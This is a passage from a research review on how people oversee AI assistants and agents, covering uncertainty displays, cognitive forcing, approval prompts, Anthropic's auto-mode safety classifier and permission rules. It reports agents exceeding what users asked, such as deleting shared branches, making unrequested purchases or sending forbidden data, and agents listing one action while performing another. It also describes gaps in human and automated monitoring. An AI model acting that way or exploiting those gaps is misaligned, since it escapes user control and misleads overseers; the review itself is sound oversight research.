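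An answer can also contain several claims, some much more likely to be correct than others, so designers have tried to show uncertainty for parts of an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers, half of them wrong. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. Others saw a score for each step in a diagram of the argument, and still others saw red shading on each word according to how low a probability the model had assigned it. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

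| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% |

None of the displays improved accuracy or changed how long people took. Shading individual words made people agree with the assistant more often overall. This may be because the shading shows how predictable each word was, not whether the claim is true. A model may give "about" and "roughly" similar probabilities but give a false date a very high one.

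People who saw a score for each step clicked on links less often than people who saw no uncertainty display (0.32 against 0.56 per question) and searched the web less often (0.25 against 0.34). They did not accept more wrong answers, so checking less did no measurable harm in this study. But they had partly replaced outside evidence with the model's estimate of its own reliability, which doesn't help when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

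*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring separate passages, raises the same concern. Some methods ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as uncertainty, so a model that repeats a false claim every time gets a low uncertainty score. Users may also assume that someone has checked the passages that are not highlighted.

### Making people think first

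Cognitive forcing adds a step or a delay so that people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people who chose which ingredient to replace in a photographed meal to cut its carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others first had to decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

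When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs, while people working without AI found it 49% of the time. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost to the AI's wrong advice.

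Across all the meals, people did about equally well with either kind of design (56% and 57% right). Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse with it when the AI was right (about 67% with forcing and 72% without, inferred from the averages).

People in this experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex but did not like them significantly less, although later papers often cite it as showing that people dislike the designs that help them. The evidence for a conflict between preference and performance is a correlation: people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong.

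*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered two hard questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing advice from a language model. One group then received plain advice, a second also got a reminder to verify it, and a third saw highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. A fourth got advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out what it was.

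These are the results for the law school questions when the advice differed from a person's own answer. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| | Good advice adopted | Bad advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

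Even after thinking first and choosing a different answer, people followed more than half of the bad advice when the AI assistant simply stated its answer. Leaving the answer unstated helped them reject more of the bad advice, but they took significantly longer.

In the bean jar task, leaving out the final calculation mainly made people ignore the advice more often. The share of good advice that moved their estimates fell from 91% to 67%, and the share of bad advice they ignored rose from 15% to 43%. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, as measured by signal detection (d′ was 0.30 with the calculation and 0.26 without it). People may have skipped the calculation because they didn't think it was worth the trouble.

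The simple reminder did best on the law school questions, but it did not reliably improve judgement on the jars. Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a reminder that appears every time. All of these rankings are uncertain because each task had only two questions.

Highlighting uncertain words made people more sceptical in Bo and colleagues' experiment but more agreeable in the medical experiment. Bo and colleagues' participants had already given their own answer and could return to it. Participants in the medical experiment could look things up, but they had not answered before seeing the assistant's answer. If answering first explains the difference, cognitive forcing and uncertainty displays might work better together than separately. An experiment could test this by having only half of the participants answer before they see the highlights.

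People's ordinary habits also suggest that working independently helps. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with an assistant whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who adopted little of it tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more on their own after verifying the answer. Those who adopted a lot kept going back to the assistant's response. The first group's habits may reflect greater ability, so requiring everyone to work that way might not have the same effect.

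### How assistants differ from an operator's automation

Schrills and Franke (2026) argue in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* that AI extends the older problems of automation rather than replacing them. The experiments on explanations support this, since people accept persuasive wrong answers much as operators accept wrong advice. But older automation mostly follows fixed rules for a narrow job, while an assistant learns from data and handles a wide range of tasks.

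AI assistants answer such a wide range of questions that it is harder to give people an independent check. The engineers who built the side view for air traffic controllers knew that every conflict would involve altitude and distance. An assistant may answer a question about tax and then one about a rash, and no single display holds the evidence for both. An assistant's weak points are also harder to put into a rule like "don't rely on it in fog". Operators are usually trained for their job, whereas people often ask an assistant about subjects they know little about.

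An assistant's stated reasons may also have little to do with how it produced the answer. When Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people, nine took ChatGPT's responses to be at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea. Palod and colleagues' participants rated the reasoning trace, which the model had written while solving the problem, as the least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful, although a different model had written it afterwards to defend an answer it had been given.

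Fok and Weld consider whether an explanation reflects the assistant's real reasons largely irrelevant to decisions about a single answer. If a link leads to the rule on airport taxis, the employee can check the answer whether or not the assistant used that rule. The real reasons matter more for predicting the next error. Someone who knows that the assistant based an answer on what companies usually do instead of the travel rules will distrust its next answer about expenses, and a good citation attached afterwards would hide that.

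Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in everyday use. Half of the answers were wrong in the work by Kim, Palod, Villavicencio and Bo and their colleagues, and a quarter in Buçinca's. Even so, people accepted about half or more of the wrong answers in most conditions. None of these experiments tested whether people catch the first wrong answer after a long run of correct ones. A test of this would give people weeks of correct answers on their own work, then one wrong answer, and compare how many catch it when shown a source, a rationale or neither.

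## Approving the plans and actions of AI agents

An AI agent is an assistant that can also use tools, so it can edit files, send email or buy a ticket as well as answer questions. Someone who gets a wrong answer from an assistant may still notice before doing anything about it. An agent may have acted on its mistake before anyone sees it. Agents therefore ask for consent, in four main ways:

| Arrangement | Coding agent | Personal agent |
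|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The user approves a list of changes before the agent starts | The user approves an itinerary before the agent books it |
| A prompt before each action | The user approves every file edit and command | The user approves every email and purchase |
| Confirming only consequential steps | The agent asks before it deletes shared data | The agent asks before it spends money |
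| A log to review afterwards | The user reads the finished changes | The user reads a list of what the agent did |

Products combine these arrangements and change them quickly. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, users of its coding agent had to approve every file change and command by default. In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate model checks risky kinds of action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. Edits inside the project skip the check because developers can review them later, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes two other coding agents, Copilot CLI and Codex, which let users approve an action once or give broader permission for a session or longer.

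### Plans that people made worse

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and change each action, some could do both and some could do neither. The table shows how often the outcome was correct.

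| Task | What went wrong without help | Neither | Checked actions | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | The plan put both in one step, so the agent did only one | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Changing an alarm | Almost nothing | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| A trip to Japan | The plan was right, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
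| All six tasks | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving people helped when it happened at the stage where the error was. People who only checked actions could not add the missing currency exchange, even if they noticed it was missing. When the plan was already right, as in the alarm task, editing it made the outcome worse. Across all six tasks, the four groups did not differ reliably.

Editing also slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, partly because three of the six already had full marks and could not improve. But people also made the plan for booking a television repair worse, even though it had room for improvement.

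Among people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three faulty ones. One participant left most plans alone because "they looked fine". Involvement also raised people's workload, with no reliable overall gain. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A better agent would write fewer faulty plans, leaving fewer chances for editing to help and more cases like the alarm.

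### How people answer prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure shows how well people catch errors, since most actions are probably harmless and people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

Anthropic therefore had a research vendor test whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command. Partway through a coding session, a prompt asked each of 1,053 paid testers to approve one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

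This is close to a test of the first failure, and it had far more participants than most experiments on displays and explanations. If we use the 97% approval rate of real users as the testers' hit rate, d′ is about 0.8 and c is about −1.5. This is a much stronger bias towards agreeing than in the first convoy experiment, where c was −0.8.

However, the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so people protecting real projects might do better. The fall over a session may also partly reflect a change in who was being prompted, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the automated alternative.

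That automated alternative blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%), a gain of less than one percentage point. If the two had erred independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so people apparently struggled with the same commands as the software.

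The automated check works less well when the danger depends on what the user meant. In one Anthropic example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete copies of the code on a shared server. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone too far, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that switching to the automated check is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

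Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) criticizes companies for treating users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to supervise. The testers' results support that criticism, since a company could cite an approval from someone who had almost no chance of noticing the problem.

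### What a prompt leaves out

Some approval prompts give users little information for judging an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Reports of mishandled files can't be used to measure how often prompts prevented damage.

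Even an exact description of an agent's next action may not be enough for the user to spot a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. The user can see the problem only by connecting the request with an earlier step.

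Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests. The fullest prompt quoted the user's original instruction and described the combined effect of the steps, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the group averages.

| | Harmful approved | Harmless approved | d′ | c | Median time | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
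|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 1.3 | −0.8 | 16 s | 27 |
| Exact action | 43% | 90% | 1.4 | −0.6 | 23 s | 32 |
| Instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 1.6 | −0.3 | 39 s | 44 |
| Combined effect | 24% | 86% | 1.8 | −0.2 | 33 s | 43 |

With fuller prompts, people were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and less inclined to approve requests overall. They also took about twice as long as with the short description and reported a much heavier workload. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The summary of the combined effect contained the same facts as the log, and it was uncertain whether the summary reduced harmful approvals more than the log did. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

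The summary did not help when the harm depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such harmful requests with either format. Hossain and colleagues did not test incorrect summaries, where reassurance would do the most damage.

Their summaries came from a record of what the agent had done, not from the agent's own account, which can differ from that record. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study in which the most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it performed. One agent listed a click on July 4th, while the screenshot showed July 9th.

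Displays of an agent's reasoning also depend on the model writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. These displays may therefore come to show less of what leads to an action.

### Rules for a personal agent

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) studied 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automated review they can't inspect. Standing rules could offer a third option. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them with 113 people who did not work in software.

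Participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, a model allowed some actions and asked participants about the rest. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

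| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set their own rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected. The difference from the group asked to approve every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the group with the model was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment.

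Not every approval was a mistake from the user's point of view. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the call.

In the group with the model, people were asked to confirm all seven unrequested actions and only three others, yet they still approved nearly half of the seven. Selective confirmation therefore does not ensure that people refuse bad actions, even when the prompts are well chosen.

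### Reviewing 200 actions or ten

Suppose a coding agent asks for approval 200 times in one long session each day, and one of the 200 actions is wrong. The user could review them in two ways:

- **A quick look** takes five seconds. It catches 17% of wrong actions among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's test. If the wrong action is equally likely to come anywhere, the average is 8%.
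- **A careful look** takes 33 seconds and catches 76% of wrong actions, as with the fullest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

| What the user reviews | Time per day | Chance of catching the wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| All 200, quickly | 17 min | 8% |
| All 200, carefully | 110 min | 76% |
| Ten at random, carefully | 5.5 min | 4% |
| Ten that include the wrong action half of the time | 5.5 min | 38% |
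| Ten that include the wrong action 90% of the time | 5.5 min | 68% |
| Ten that never include the wrong action | 5.5 min | 0% |

Careful review of every action appears most likely to catch the wrong one, but it takes nearly two hours, and few people would stay careful for 200 prompts. Carefully reviewing ten actions chosen at random is worse than glancing at all of them. Reviewing ten beats glancing at all 200 only if the ten include the wrong action more than about 11% of the time (.08 / .76), and the reviewer will miss any wrong action outside the ten.

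The 76% is probably optimistic, because half of the requests in that experiment were harmful and people expected trouble. If users refused only 54% of the wrong actions they saw, as in Yan's group with the model, they would catch 49% of all wrong actions under the 90% selection.

The result therefore depends mainly on how the system chooses the ten. A system that examines only the next action would probably pass over report.csv, because sending an ordinary file to an approved recipient looks routine. Hossain and colleagues tested their own monitoring software on 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and it detected 69 with its full record of those steps but only 16 without it.

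A designer could also choose which actions need approval by how much harm they might do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through the company's programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 200 actions would include one or two. Approving those would take little time, so the designer could also require approval for other actions, such as those that affect other people. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for coding but reviews each action when the agent comments on colleagues' code. However, the 0.8% estimate comes from a model's classification of individual actions, and a series of reversible changes can still do damage if nobody notices in time to undo them.

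### Checking during the work or afterwards

Mistakes also build up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can mean redoing most of the work.

Zhou and colleagues built a model that determines when an AI agent should ask a person to check its work. The model compares the time a check takes with the expected time to find an error later, correct it and repeat the steps that followed. In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, checks timed by the model shortened tasks by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

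The model assumes that a user who checks the work will recognise whether it is right. In the earlier eight-person study, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 runs. The experiment shows that well-timed checks save time when people can recognise errors, but it does not show that the checks make people better at recognising them.

Reviewing a log afterwards also has problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found the usual step-by-step records cumbersome for checking an agent's work. Their new design helped people find errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues note that it also increased false confidence. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents small tasks, which made later review easier. Later review suits code that a developer can still change,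 but it comes too late for an email or a payment that can't be recalled.

As users of Claude Code gain experience, they seem to move from approving actions to stepping in when needed. Anthropic found that newer users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, users go from interrupting 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) to interrupting about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and argues against laws that would require people to approve every action.

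The argument against such laws is reasonable given how few dangerous commands the testers caught, but the interruptions are weak evidence that experienced users catch more errors. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give agents harder work that needs more guidance. Testing whether they catch more errors would require researchers to insert the same wrong action into the work of people who approve each step and people who monitor, then count how many in each group stop it before it does harm.
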